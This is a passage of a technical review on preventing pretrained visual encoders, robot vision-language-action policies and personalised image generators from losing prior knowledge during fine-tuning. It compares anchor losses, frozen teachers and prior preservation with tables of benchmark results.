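CLIP's training does little to make an encoder keep such detail. The caption "two dogs on a beach" fits a photograph whatever the pattern of the sand, so recording the pattern does not help match the photograph to its caption. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) similarly argues that CLIP gets no feedback from reconstruction, which limits how well it captures fine detail.

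A frozen encoder's features still retain some image detail. In *UniLIP*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the features of frozen InternViT, a CLIP-like encoder with 300 million weights. It comes from InternVL3, a language model that answers questions about pictures. The reconstructions were recognisable but blurry, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 16.3 decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, so 16.3 corresponds to a typical error of about 15% of the full range. Fine-tuning the encoder as well raised PSNR to 24.6, an error of about 6%.

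Most image generators avoid the problem by using a separate encoder, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and rebuild images but captures little of their meaning. A model that both answers questions and edits images then needs two encoders, and must relate two unrelated descriptions of the same image. Tang and colleagues took JanusFlow, which has one encoder for understanding and a VAE for generation, and replaced both with a single encoder trained by their method. This halved the image tokens needed for editing, from 1,152 to 576. After equal further training, the single-encoder version scored 3.09 on an editing test, against 2.95 for the original design.

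### UniLIP's two stages

In the first stage, the encoder stays frozen while the pixel decoder learns to rebuild pictures from its features. The decoder comes from an existing autoencoder, but the layers that connect it to the encoder start from random weights. In the second stage the encoder trains too, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{pixel}} + L_{\text{perceptual}} + \lambda\,\|F - F_0\|^2.$$

Here $F$ is the encoder's current output, $F_0$ is the frozen copy's output on the same image, and $\lambda = 1$. The perceptual loss compares the features that another trained network extracts from the original and reconstructed images. The encoder's learning rate is a tenth of the decoder's, a precaution that some robot training also uses.

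The anchor and the new loss apply to the same pictures, and there are no control inputs. In the two-weight example earlier, this meant that new behaviour could only be gained by giving up some of the old, because both losses acted on the same output. Here the anchor acts on the encoder's features, while the reconstruction loss acts on the decoder's output, and the decoder can learn to amplify small changes in the features. Suppose the encoder records whether a patch is light or dark by shifting one feature up or down by 0.05. The anchor loss for that shift is only 0.0025, and the decoder can multiply the shift by 20 to recover the full difference. Halving the shift would quarter the penalty, and the decoder would only need to double its multiplier. This works as long as the feature does not already vary much for other reasons.

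The encoder has ample capacity for such shifts. For a 448 by 448 pixel image, the smaller version of UniLIP produces 256 feature vectors of 896 numbers each, and the decoder receives each vector compressed to 32 numbers. Tang and colleagues explain their results similarly, arguing that pixel detail takes up little capacity, so slight adjustments to the features are enough.

### What each precaution contributes

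The table shows the results of leaving out the precautions. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general picture understanding, and TextVQA consists of questions about text in pictures. Both scores are percentages.

| Training of the encoder | PSNR | MMBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 16.26 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| No precautions | 26.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Two stages and lower learning rate, no anchor | 25.28 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
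| Two stages and anchor, full learning rate | 25.11 | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| Anchor and lower learning rate, single stage | 24.61 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| All three | 24.62 | 72.6 | 74.7 |

The anchor matters far more than the other two precautions. A lower learning rate is a poor substitute for an anchor, as Li and Hoiem had already found, though it does help the anchored encoder to keep reading text. All three precautions together lower PSNR by 1.4 decibels, which means the typical pixel error rises from about 5% to about 6%. But they also lower the FID between rebuilt and original pictures, called rFID, from 0.43 to 0.31 (lower is better).

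Training in two stages hardly changes the final scores, but it saves time. With a single stage, the randomly initialised connecting layers send meaningless gradients back into the encoder. The anchor cannot prevent this drift, because its gradient is zero until the features have moved. The anchor loss peaked at 0.094 in the single-stage run and at 0.050 in the two-stage run, and the single-stage run needed four times as many steps to recover its understanding scores. Even with two stages, the features first moved away from the frozen ones and then moved back toward them, and the anchor loss settled at about 0.02.

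The exact anchor weight mattered very little. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered PSNR from 25.03 to 24.28 and raised MMBench from 71.7 to 72.8. By contrast, going from no anchor to $\lambda = 0.1$ raised MMBench by 53 points and lowered PSNR by only 0.25 decibels. A plausible explanation is that many encoders can reconstruct pictures about equally well but most of them don't preserve the old features, so even a weak penalty is enough to steer training towards one that does.

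### What the zeros mean

Tang and colleagues tested each encoder by putting it into InternVL3 without retraining the language model, which had learned to use the original features. An encoder that kept all its information but rearranged it would fail this test, so the unanchored encoder's score of zero doesn't prove that it lost all its information about the content of pictures.

MMBench scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The test repeats each question with the answers in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time, so a model that guesses also scores close to zero. MME-P, a yes-or-no test, is more informative. Each picture comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Out of 2,000 points, random guessing earns about 750, and answering "yes" every time earns 500. The encoder trained with no precautions scored 124.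 If the features had merely become uninformative, the language model should have guessed. A score this low almost certainly means that the language model often failed to give a usable answer, which points to a mismatch between it and the features.

That does not show that the information survived. In *UniFlow*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned an encoder for reconstruction, but trained the language model on the new encoder's features, which should remove most of the mismatch. Understanding still suffered when they gave the reconstruction loss more weight than the anchor. Reconstruction training with too weak an anchor therefore seems either to destroy information about content or to leave it in a form that a language model doesn't learn to use from ordinary training. UniLIP's zeros probably reflect both this damage and the mismatch, in unknown proportions.

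A linear probe on UniLIP's unanchored encoder would show more directly how much that encoder lost. Tang and colleagues probed only the original encoder (79.8% on ImageNet) and the finished one (79.5%).

The language model was left untouched and could not adapt to changes in the finished encoder's features, so an unchanged MMBench score is good evidence that those features stayed compatible with it. There is less evidence for the suggestion that learning to reconstruct images also improved understanding. On MMVP, which tests visual details that CLIP-like encoders tend to miss, the score rose from 67.3% to 68.7%, or about four more correct answers out of 300. With a larger language model, the gain was a single answer.

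The added detail is more clearly useful for editing. When Tang and colleagues encoded the picture being edited with the original encoder instead of the fine-tuned one, the score on the same editing test fell from 3.81 to 3.42. The edited pictures matched the instructions but lost the subject's identity and texture.

### UniFlow: a different anchor strength for each layer

UniLIP anchors only the encoder's final output. Yue and colleagues argue that this constraint is too weak and that an anchor should account for what each layer does. Deep layers should stay close to the original because they carry most of the information about meaning, while shallow layers need more freedom to change because they carry fine detail.

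UniFlow measures the average cosine distance $\alpha_l$ (one minus the cosine) between the fine-tuned and frozen features at each layer $l$ of $L$. The anchor loss is the weighted sum $\sum_l w_l\alpha_l$, with weights

$$w_l = \frac{(l/L)\,e^{\beta\alpha_l}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}(k/L)\,e^{\beta\alpha_k}}.$$

The factor $l/L$ makes the anchor stricter in deeper layers. The exponential factor gives more weight to layers that have drifted far, and $\beta$ controls how much more.

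These two factors can work against each other. In a 24-layer encoder, $l/L$ alone gives layer 24 four times the weight of layer 6. If layer 6 has drifted to a cosine distance of 0.5 and layer 24 only to 0.05, setting $\beta = 2$, as Yue and colleagues did, reduces that ratio to about 1.6. With $\beta = 5$, layer 6 would have more than twice the weight of layer 24, even though $l/L$ is meant to anchor earlier layers more loosely.

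The results are consistent with this, though the differences are small. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 raised PSNR from 31.99 to 33.23 and MME-P from 1,496 to 1,505. At $\beta = 5$, both fell, to 32.88 and 1,489. In a separate comparison, anchoring only the final layer favoured reconstruction, while anchoring all layers equally favoured understanding. Weights that grew with depth improved on both, and adding the exponential factor gave the best overall result.

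This agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues, who found that matching only the last layer did not work well. But the final-layer version may also have done worse because UniFlow's language model takes its image features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, which an anchor on the final layer constrains only indirectly. In UniLIP, the anchor applies to the same features that the language model uses, which may be why anchoring one layer was enough.

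When Yue and colleagues gave the anchor more weight than the reconstruction loss, it favoured understanding but made reconstruction worse. Yet a model trained with equal weights scored 35 points higher on MME-P than one trained with the anchor alone. Because the anchor alone leaves the encoder unchanged, this is in effect a comparison with the original encoder. The result supports the idea that learning to reconstruct can help understanding a little, at least when the language model can learn to use the new detail.

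UniFlow reconstructs images much more accurately than UniLIP, with a PSNR of 32.5 against 24.6 at the same resolution. Its anchor probably explains little of this difference, because UniFlow also uses a different decoder and gives it 1,024 vectors of 64 numbers per image, eight times as many numbers as UniLIP's decoder receives.

### RPiAE: whether the length of a feature matters

UniFlow's cosine distance ignores the length of a feature vector. *RPiAE* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ignoring length does serious harm. Gong and colleagues wanted features that an image generator could learn to produce and a decoder could turn into pixels. Generators learn features more easily when similar pictures have similar features, as they do in encoders trained for understanding. Gong and colleagues therefore started from DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, and fine-tuned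 it for reconstruction with an anchor to a frozen copy.

They tried two anchor losses. One uses the squared distance between the features, and the other first scales both features to length 1, which makes it a form of cosine anchoring. They measured reconstruction with rFID and generation with gFID, the FID of images from a generator trained on the resulting features.

| Anchor loss | rFID | gFID |
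|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.53 | 3.93 |
| Squared distance after scaling to length 1 | 0.16 | 9.85 |

Scaling the features improved reconstruction but made generation much worse. Gong and colleagues explain that scaling discards the information in a feature's length and lets the encoder drift further from the original.

Some algebra shows what the plain squared distance adds. If the fine-tuned feature has length $r$, the frozen one has length $r_0$, and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

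$$\|F - F_0\|^2 = (r - r_0)^2 + 2rr_0(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The first term penalises changes in length. The second is a cosine penalty multiplied by $2rr_0$, so it constrains the direction of long features more strongly than that of short ones. The squared-distance and cosine losses can therefore differ greatly in strength at the same anchor weight. For features of length 30, the squared distance penalises a small change in direction 1,800 times as much as one minus the cosine does.

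The scaled version may therefore have done worse simply because it was a weaker anchor. When Gong and colleagues kept the squared distance but reduced its weight from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, rFID improved from 0.50 to 0.33 and then to 0.22. Meanwhile, the score on GenEval, which tests whether generated pictures match their prompts, fell from 0.75 to 0.69 and then to 0.65. The scaled anchor seems to continue this trend, with an even lower rFID and poor generation.

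One detail of their method counts against this explanation. During training they multiply the anchor loss by an adaptive weight, the size of the reconstruction loss's gradient divided by the size of the anchor's. This should correct for a difference in scale, but only up to a fixed maximum, so a loss with very small gradients could still be too weak. A fair test would compare the whole trade-off curve for each distance. (The adaptive weight is useful in itself. With the squared distance, it improved rFID from 0.68 to 0.53 and gFID from 7.56 to 3.93, perhaps because it strengthens the anchor early in training, when the anchor's own gradient is close to zero.)

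Other results also make it doubtful that ignoring length is always harmful. Tang and colleagues got a PSNR of 24.82 and an MMBench score of 72.2 when they used the cosine distance in UniLIP with the same weight of 1, against 24.62 and 72.6 with the squared distance. Both cosine scores fall between those for the squared distance at weights of 0.1 and 1, as one would expect if the cosine distance were a slightly weaker anchor, although its rFID was a little worse than at either weight. A classification loss, which supervises only the image as a whole, worked much worse than a feature distance, reducing MMBench to 53.6. Yue and colleagues trained a generator on features from their own cosine-anchored DINOv2 and got a gFID of 5.16. Their encoder was larger and the rest of their system differed, but this result is much closer to RPiAE's 3.93 than to its 9.85.

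Length could still matter more for generation than for answering questions. A generator must learn the whole distribution of the features, including their lengths, whereas a language model may tolerate some variation in length. This could also explain why a fourfold change in the anchor weight clearly affected generation in RPiAE, while a fiftyfold change hardly affected UniLIP's test scores. The squared distance is the safer default when another network takes the raw features as input, but the evidence does not show that it works better than a cosine anchor of equal strength.

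*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) also keeps CLIP's image encoder from drifting by using a squared distance to a frozen copy, while the encoder learns from DINOv2 which images are similar. The paper's other loss uses normalised embeddings. If this distance does too, it also amounts to cosine anchoring.

### Whether the encoder needs to change at all

A simpler way to preserve an encoder is to keep it frozen, and a strong decoder can make up for much of what the frozen encoder leaves out. With RPiAE's own decoder, unfreezing the encoder improved rFID only from 0.62 to 0.50, and GenEval stayed about the same (0.76 frozen, 0.75 trained). Ratings of edited images rose from 8.03 to 8.34 out of 10 for quality and from 5.04 to 5.23 for following instructions. With a weaker decoder, unfreezing improved rFID more, from 1.35 to 0.65, but edits followed instructions slightly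 less well.

*One Layer Is Enough* (2025) keeps the encoder frozen and compresses its features. One decoder restores the features, and another turns them into pixels. Gong and colleagues compared this method with RPiAE using the same generator. It had the better gFID, 2.08 against 2.25, but RPiAE took the lead, 1.51 against 1.70, when both used guidance, a sampling technique that improves image quality. RPiAE's advantage was clearer in reconstruction, with an rFID of 0.50 against 0.68.

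*UniSpace* (2026) gets more detail out of a mostly frozen encoder by changing only the patch embedding, the first layer, which turns small squares of the picture into vectors. With DINOv2's later layers frozen, it reached a PSNR of 30.8 and an rFID of 0.14, compared with 21.3 and 0.50 for RPiAE, which started from a DINOv2 encoder of the same size. The two are not directly comparable because RPiAE compresses its features to suit a generator, but the result shows that the frozen layers can carry much more detail than they normally receive. The final features may still change, because the new first layer alters the input to the frozen layers. A language model fitted to the old features could then face the mismatch that UniLIP's anchor prevents.

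*SenseNova-U1* (2026) uses no pretrained vision encoder and reports that its representations keep both meaning and pixel detail. A model built this way has no earlier encoder to preserve, but it has to learn from its own training what UniLIP gets from InternViT.

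## Training robot policies without losing visual knowledge

A robot policy chooses the robot's next movement from what its cameras show. Demonstrations of robots at work are expensive to collect, so developers often start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and fine-tune it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces actions. An encoder turns the camera image into one vector per patch, a language model processes these vectors together with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate", and the VLA outputs a short movement of the arm and gripper. OpenVLA, an open model that Shenfeld and colleagues also used to study forgetting, has two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and outputs actions as rarely used tokens from its language model's vocabulary. Other VLAs, such as π0, add a flow model that generates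 movements instead of images.

Robot policies usually learn only by imitating demonstrations, which show few objects and rooms. If every demonstration uses a green mug, the policy can lower its loss without learning to use the word "green". Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, trained a robot arm on such demonstrations and asked it for a pink mug. It picked up the green one in 90% of trials.

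### How much visual knowledge is lost

Dalal and colleagues also tested their model on GQA, a set of questions about the objects in pictures and how they are arranged. Plain fine-tuning removed 94% of the model's accuracy within 10,000 steps. But a model trained only to output actions may lose its ability to answer in words before its ability to tell objects apart.

A linear probe avoids this problem. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) trained one on OpenVLA's visual features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. Plain fine-tuning lowered the probe's accuracy only slightly, from 79.9% to 77.5%. But this OpenVLA had already been through extensive robot training, so some of the damage may have happened earlier.

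Kachaev and colleagues looked for that earlier damage by comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. Their test, VL-Think, has a simulated robot put a carrot on whichever board matches the instruction. Scores fell from 48% to 29% for traffic signs and from 62% to 32% for weather symbols, but stayed at 69% for colours, perhaps because robot data often include colour words. The comparison is not quite fair, because Prismatic only had to identify where the board was, while OpenVLA had to move the carrot there. But clumsy movement would have lowered the colour score too, so the uneven losses suggest that OpenVLA lost visual knowledge that its robot data didn't cover.

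### Aligning each patch with a frozen teacher

Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, using LoRA and an added loss that compares its inner features with those of a frozen vision encoder, the teacher. For each training image:

1. The teacher, C-RADIOv3, produces a vector $z_j$ of 768 numbers for each of the $k$ image patches. Kachaev and colleagues compute these vectors once, before training.
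2. OpenVLA processes the same image. At layer 16, in the middle of its language model, each patch has a vector $h_j$ of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small network $P$, the projector, turns $h_j$ into a vector $u_j = P(h_j)$ of the teacher's size. The projector is frozen too.
4. The loss compares the two vectors for each patch by their cosine.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos(u_j, z_j), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

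This loss starts above its minimum, unlike Safe-CLIP's cosine anchor. The teacher is a different network, and *FiberTune* (2026), a follow-up method, describes the projector's fixed weights as random. Nothing makes $u_j$ resemble $z_j$ at first, so the loss pulls the features towards something new from the first step. Consistent with this, the linear probe reached 82.1% after aligned fine-tuning, higher than before fine-tuning, while the teacher's own features scored 87.3%.

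Kachaev and colleagues justify using an outside teacher with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that strong models trained on different data converge on similar representations. If so, any good encoder can supply the knowledge the VLA is losing.

The 13 simulated test conditions were all outside the training distribution. "Semantic" tests used new objects or reworded instructions, "vision" tests changed textures or added image noise, and "execution" tests changed starting positions or moved an object during the task. The table gives the policies' average success in percent.

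| Fine-tuning method | Semantic | Vision | Execution | All 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.4 | 66.0 | 33.3 | 53.6 |
| Frozen image encoder | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Aligned with the teacher | 60.6 | 72.4 | 38.7 | 60.1 |

Alignment helped in 12 of the 13 conditions. In the other, where an object moves during the task, success fell from 23% to 20%. It fell further, to between 14% and 16%, when $\lambda$ was 1 or more, which suggests that strong alignment with general visual features can interfere with quick corrections. None of the tests used familiar conditions, so they did not measure whether alignment reduces success there.

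### Which layer, projector and teacher

Aligning the language model's middle layers worked better than aligning the image encoder, which lowered the semantic score from 61% to 55% and the vision score from 72% to 66%. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that most of the damage happens where the model combines vision with language. The exact layer seems to matter less than they suggest in their summary. Averaged over all 13 tests, their detailed results are 60% for layers 16 and 20, 59% for layers 26 and 30, and 58% for layer 8. Aligning a range of layers at once gave only 55% to 56%. UniFlow benefited from anchoring every layer, but it anchored each layer to its own earlier features. Here, several layers had to match the same outside target.

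Making the projector trainable lowered the semantic score from 61% to 54%. A trainable projector can learn to match the teacher from whatever features it receives, which reduces the loss without improving the VLA.

The choice of teacher mattered more. The detailed results average 60% with C-RADIOv3, 56% to 57% with two sizes of DINOv2, 55% with Theia (an encoder designed for robots) and 45% with SigLIP, against 54% with no teacher. SigLIP's scores in the summary table are higher and do not match the detailed results. C-RADIOv3 did better than DINOv2 and SigLIP, the kinds of encoder OpenVLA started from, so the teacher need not be a copy of the model's own encoder.

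The real gain is probably somewhat smaller than 6.5 points, because the published settings are the best of many that Kachaev and colleagues compared on these same tests. Changing only $\lambda$ gave averages of 56% to 58%.

### When an outside teacher does harm

Aligning a good policy with an outside teacher can also make it worse. In *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) aligned π0.5, a stronger successor to π0, with eleven standard vision encoders, one at a time. None raised the policy's success in familiar scenes by more than one point, and all lowered its success by 10 to 39 points when the textures, lighting and surrounding objects changed.

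Their explanation is that a policy needs features that group situations by what the robot should do next. To measure this, they take a moment from a demonstration, find the ten moments in the same task with the most similar features, and compare what the expert did over the 50 steps after each. A score of 1 means the expert's actions were identical, and 0 means they were no more alike than after random moments. Across 14 teachers, this score correlated strongly (0.87) with the aligned policy's success in changed scenes. A teacher's ImageNet accuracy did not predict success.

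The same measure helps explain why alignment worked for OpenVLA. DINOv2 scores 0.51 and a later version of OpenVLA scores 0.31, and aligning that version with DINOv2 raised its average success from 17.5% to 25.8%. But π0.5 already scores higher than every standard encoder tested, so alignment pulls it towards features that are worse for choosing actions. Even a weak policy can come to score higher during training than the encoder it is aligned with. With SmolVLA, a small VLA, Zhang and colleagues got 36.2% success when they switched off the alignment loss after a third of training, 35.9% when they kept it on throughout, and 31.6% when they never used it.

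Using a frozen copy of the model as the reference avoids having to choose a teacher. Dalal and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the fine-tuned and frozen features at every layer of the language model, but only at the positions that hold the image and the instruction. The positions that gather information for the action could still change freely, much as UniLIP's decoder could. On LIBERO-PRO, which rewords instructions and swaps or rearranges objects, average success was 43.1% with the vision-language model frozen, 61.0% with plain fine-tuning and 68.1% with the penalty. Their full method, which also trains the model to name the direction of each movement, reached 71.9% and kept about 65% of the original accuracy on GQA. It also beat plain fine-tuning on the standard version of the tasks, so the penalty did not appear to hurt performance there.

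### One frozen encoder and one trainable encoder

Another option is to keep the old features and learn new ones alongside them. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, gave the policy two image encoders, one frozen and one trainable, and concatenated their outputs. If a model had only one encoder, they copied it and froze the copy. OpenVLA already had two, so they froze one. This design has no $\lambda$ to set because the later layers learn how much to use each set of features, but nothing forces those layers to use the frozen features.

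On simulated scenes that resembled the training data, the dual encoder alone raised OpenVLA's success rate from 35.0% to 55.6%. It added little once Grover and colleagues also wrote actions as strings of digits and mixed in questions about pictures as a form of replay. With those two changes, the success rate was 78.2% without the dual encoder and 78.5% with it.

The dual encoder made more difference in unfamiliar conditions. With new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, it raised the success rate from 73.1% to 76.6%. When the instruction to pick up a can was reworded, it raised the rate from 62.5% to 84.5%. On a second task with reworded instructions, however, it lowered the rate from 82.1% to 78.2%.

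The frozen encoder has to run whenever the robot does, whereas the developer can discard a teacher after training. The full method increased the time per action on OpenVLA from 1.53 to 2.30 seconds, partly because it also uses longer action strings.

### Evidence that the encoder needs to change

Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, found that limiting how fast the encoder learns can seriously harm performance on a new task. They studied large behaviour models, which are policies already trained on many robot tasks, mainly to test whether the action generator should start from something better than random noise. Changing the starting distribution mostly made no difference, while the encoder's learning rate mattered far more. When they cut that rate to a tenth of the action generator's, success on eight simulated tasks fell from 56–59% to 41–43% across three starting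 distributions. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, success fell from 37% to 28%.

UniLIP used the same ratio of learning rates and lost little reconstruction quality. But a robot may need details that its encoder barely represents, such as the exact gap between the gripper and a block.

This result is strong evidence against slowing the encoder by default, but weaker evidence against anchoring it. A low learning rate slows useful and harmful changes alike, whereas an anchor loss can let the encoder learn quickly in directions the loss does not penalise. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the slower encoder may have needed longer. Xu and colleagues measured success on the training tasks, so forgetting and robustness to new conditions remain open questions.

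Freezing the encoder completely often hurts performance even more. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing lowered success in simulation by 21 to 42 percentage points across three models, possibly because web pictures look so different from a robot's view. In *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), which followed the same recipe, freezing cut success by 40% and the match between visual features and movements by about as much.

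### When holding the encoder protects and when it starves the task

How a model was pretrained seems to strongly affect how much performance it loses when its vision-language model is frozen during fine-tuning. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, froze the whole vision-language model and trained only the action generator. On long tasks, π0 fell from 85% to 30% and π0.5 from 98% to 47%, while three recent versions of NVIDIA's GR00T changed by at most 6 points. GR00T's developers had kept its vision-language model largely frozen during robot pretraining, so its action generator had learned to work from fixed features. In the π models, both parts had trained together. The two families differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot prove that pretraining explains the gap.

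The quality of the frozen features also matters. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that freezing both image encoders raised success from 13.5% to 20.0% on familiar tasks and from 8.9% to 15.0% on unfamiliar ones. Freezing only DINOv2 raised success further, to 30.5% and 33.6%. They started from an ordinary vision-language model, whose encoders were intact. Kachaev and colleagues started from OpenVLA, and earlier work cited in *MAPS* had found that robot training damaged OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder. Freezing that encoder would preserve the damage, whereas an outside teacher could help repair it. This may partly explain why their frozen policy did so badly, though it hardly accounts for a success rate of 2.5%. The benefit in *MAPS* may also partly reflect how poorly plain fine-tuning worked there, since *VLM4VLA* reached about 50% with plain fine-tuning in the same simulator.

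Huang and colleagues conclude that a soft limit is safer than freezing. They recommend a tight limit for the vision encoders and a looser one for the language layers, which have to learn to produce actions. When they froze the language layers, their policy almost never succeeded.

One result from Xu and colleagues suggests that limiting how far the encoder moves need not reduce performance much. When the action generator started from random noise, the average cosine similarity between fine-tuned and original embeddings was about 0.84. When it started from the pretrained policy's own actions, the encoder moved much further, to a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.64, yet success in simulation was about the same. The encoder had to change for the policy to learn the tasks, but the smaller change was enough. An anchor loss could steer training toward the solution closer to the original, provided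 that the encoder's learning rate stays high enough to reach it.

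## Teaching an image generator a new subject from a few pictures

Robot policies lose visual knowledge while training on a thousand or more demonstrations. Personalising an image generator uses far less data, typically three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. After training, the generator should be able to produce images of the same dog on a beach, in a firefighter's outfit or in the style of Monet.

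*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual procedure. To teach a generator a particular dog, it captions every photograph of that dog "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token with little meaning of its own, and fine-tunes all the generator's layers. The word "dog" lets the generator use what it has already learned about how dogs look and move, while [V] comes to mean this particular dog.

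Fine-tuning can fail in several ways. Because "dog" appears in every caption, the generator may start to draw this dog for any prompt containing that word, a failure that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. It may also ignore the rest of the prompt and reproduce the photographs, including the sofa. Or it may follow the prompt but repeat the same few poses and camera angles.

Papers on this task usually report two scores. The subject-fidelity score is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated images and the photographs, often from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The prompt-fidelity score uses CLIP to compare each image with its prompt. A generator that copied the photographs would score very well on subject fidelity and badly on prompt fidelity, so neither score is very informative alone. Both scores normally come from images of the new subject, so they don't show whether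 the prompt "a dog" still produces a variety of dogs.

### Prior preservation: training on the frozen model's own images

To counter language drift and the loss of variety, Ruiz and colleagues added a prior preservation loss. Before fine-tuning, the frozen generator makes up to about 1,000 images from the prompt "a dog". Training then uses these images alongside the photographs. In each step:

1. Take a photograph $x$ with its caption $c$ ("a [V] dog"), and a generated image $x'$ with its caption $c'$ ("a dog").
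2. Add random noise to each, giving $x_t$ and $x'_{t'}$.
3. Train the generator to recover both clean images.

If $\hat x_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of the clean image, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\|\hat x_\theta(x_t, c) - x\|^2 + \lambda\, w_{t'}\,\|\hat x_\theta(x'_{t'}, c') - x'\|^2\Big],$$

where $w_t$ weights the noise levels. Ruiz and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and trained for about 1,000 steps, which took five minutes. On 30 subjects, DreamBooth scored 0.668 for subject fidelity and 0.305 for prompt fidelity with Stable Diffusion, and 0.696 and 0.306 with Google's Imagen. Textual Inversion, which freezes the whole generator and learns only an embedding for the new word, scored 0.569 and 0.255 with Stable Diffusion. Freezing everything therefore gave worse results on both measures.

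The frozen model generates the images $x'$, but the loss does not use its predictions. Prior preservation is therefore a form of replay with generated data, and it can pull the fine-tuned model away from the frozen one. Suppose a noisy image could equally well have come from two clean images, one with a certain pixel at 1 and the other with it at −1. The frozen model predicts the average, 0. If only the first image is in the generated set, the loss pulls the prediction towards 1, even though the fine-tuned model has not yet forgotten anything. A loss that compared the two models' predictions would be zero at this point. With enough generated images, the pulls towards 1 and −1 would balance, but a few hundred cannot cover every possibility.

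Using real photographs instead of generated images does not help. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) tried Flickr portraits and got visible artefacts, apparently because the portraits differed too much from what Stable Diffusion generates for the same word. Marek and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where ordinary training on another model's data increased forgetting. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that on some datasets prior preservation, even with the model's own images, visibly degraded ordinary images of the class it was meant to protect.

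### Direct Consistency Optimization: a brake on the reference photographs

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that the auxiliary images themselves shift the model. After they trained SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, with prior preservation, it matched prompts better than it had before fine-tuning. This improvement shows that the model had moved away from the original, and it came with a loss of subject fidelity.

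Lee and colleagues also compared whole trade-off curves between subject fidelity and prompt fidelity. Prior preservation stayed on roughly the same curve as plain fine-tuning, with better prompt fidelity and worse subject fidelity. Halving $\lambda$ moved it part of the way back toward plain fine-tuning, raising subject fidelity from 0.532 to 0.547 and lowering prompt fidelity from 0.864 to 0.850. These scores come from DINOv2 and SigLIP, so they are on a different scale from DreamBooth's. Stopping plain fine-tuning halfway also gave a point on the same curve.

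Their alternative, Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO), needs no auxiliary images. It starts from an objective familiar from reinforcement learning,

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model, $p_0$ is the frozen one, and $r(x)$ would measure how well an image matches the reference photographs. Nobody has a good formula for $r$. But for any $r$, the best model satisfies $p_\theta(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which rearranges to $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}$ plus a constant. Every fine-tuned model therefore implies a reward, and training can raise this implied reward on the photographs without anyone having to define it.

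A diffusion model's exact probabilities are too expensive to compute, so DCO uses its errors in predicting noise instead. Let $e_\theta$ be the fine-tuned model's squared error on a noisy photograph, and $e_0$ the frozen model's error on the same input. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(e_0 - e_\theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DCO}} = \beta\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(e_0 - e_\theta)\big)\big]\,\nabla e_\theta.$$

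This is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning, $\nabla e_\theta$, multiplied by a constant and by the factor in square brackets. Lee and colleagues used $\beta = 1000$. The factor starts at 0.5, when the two models are identical. It falls to 0.27 when the fine-tuned model's error is 0.001 below the frozen model's, and to 0.007 when the error is 0.005 below, so the model almost stops learning from that input.

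The DCO loss holds back an update only when the fine-tuned model is already better than the frozen one at denoising that photograph, although Lee and colleagues describe it as holding back an update when the deviation from the frozen model is large. If the fine-tuned model is worse by 0.005, the factor is 0.993, so training continues at nearly full strength. Because the factor is never negative, the loss never pulls the model back towards the frozen one. The photographs are also its only inputs, so any protection for other prompts is indirect.

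Even so, DCO reached a better trade-off curve than plain fine-tuning, and early stopping did not, probably because early stopping ends all learning at once, whereas DCO slows it separately for each photograph and noise level. The 12 participants in a user study preferred DCO to plain fine-tuning in 55% of comparisons for subject fidelity and 73% for prompt fidelity. They preferred it to prior preservation in 82% and 58%, respectively.

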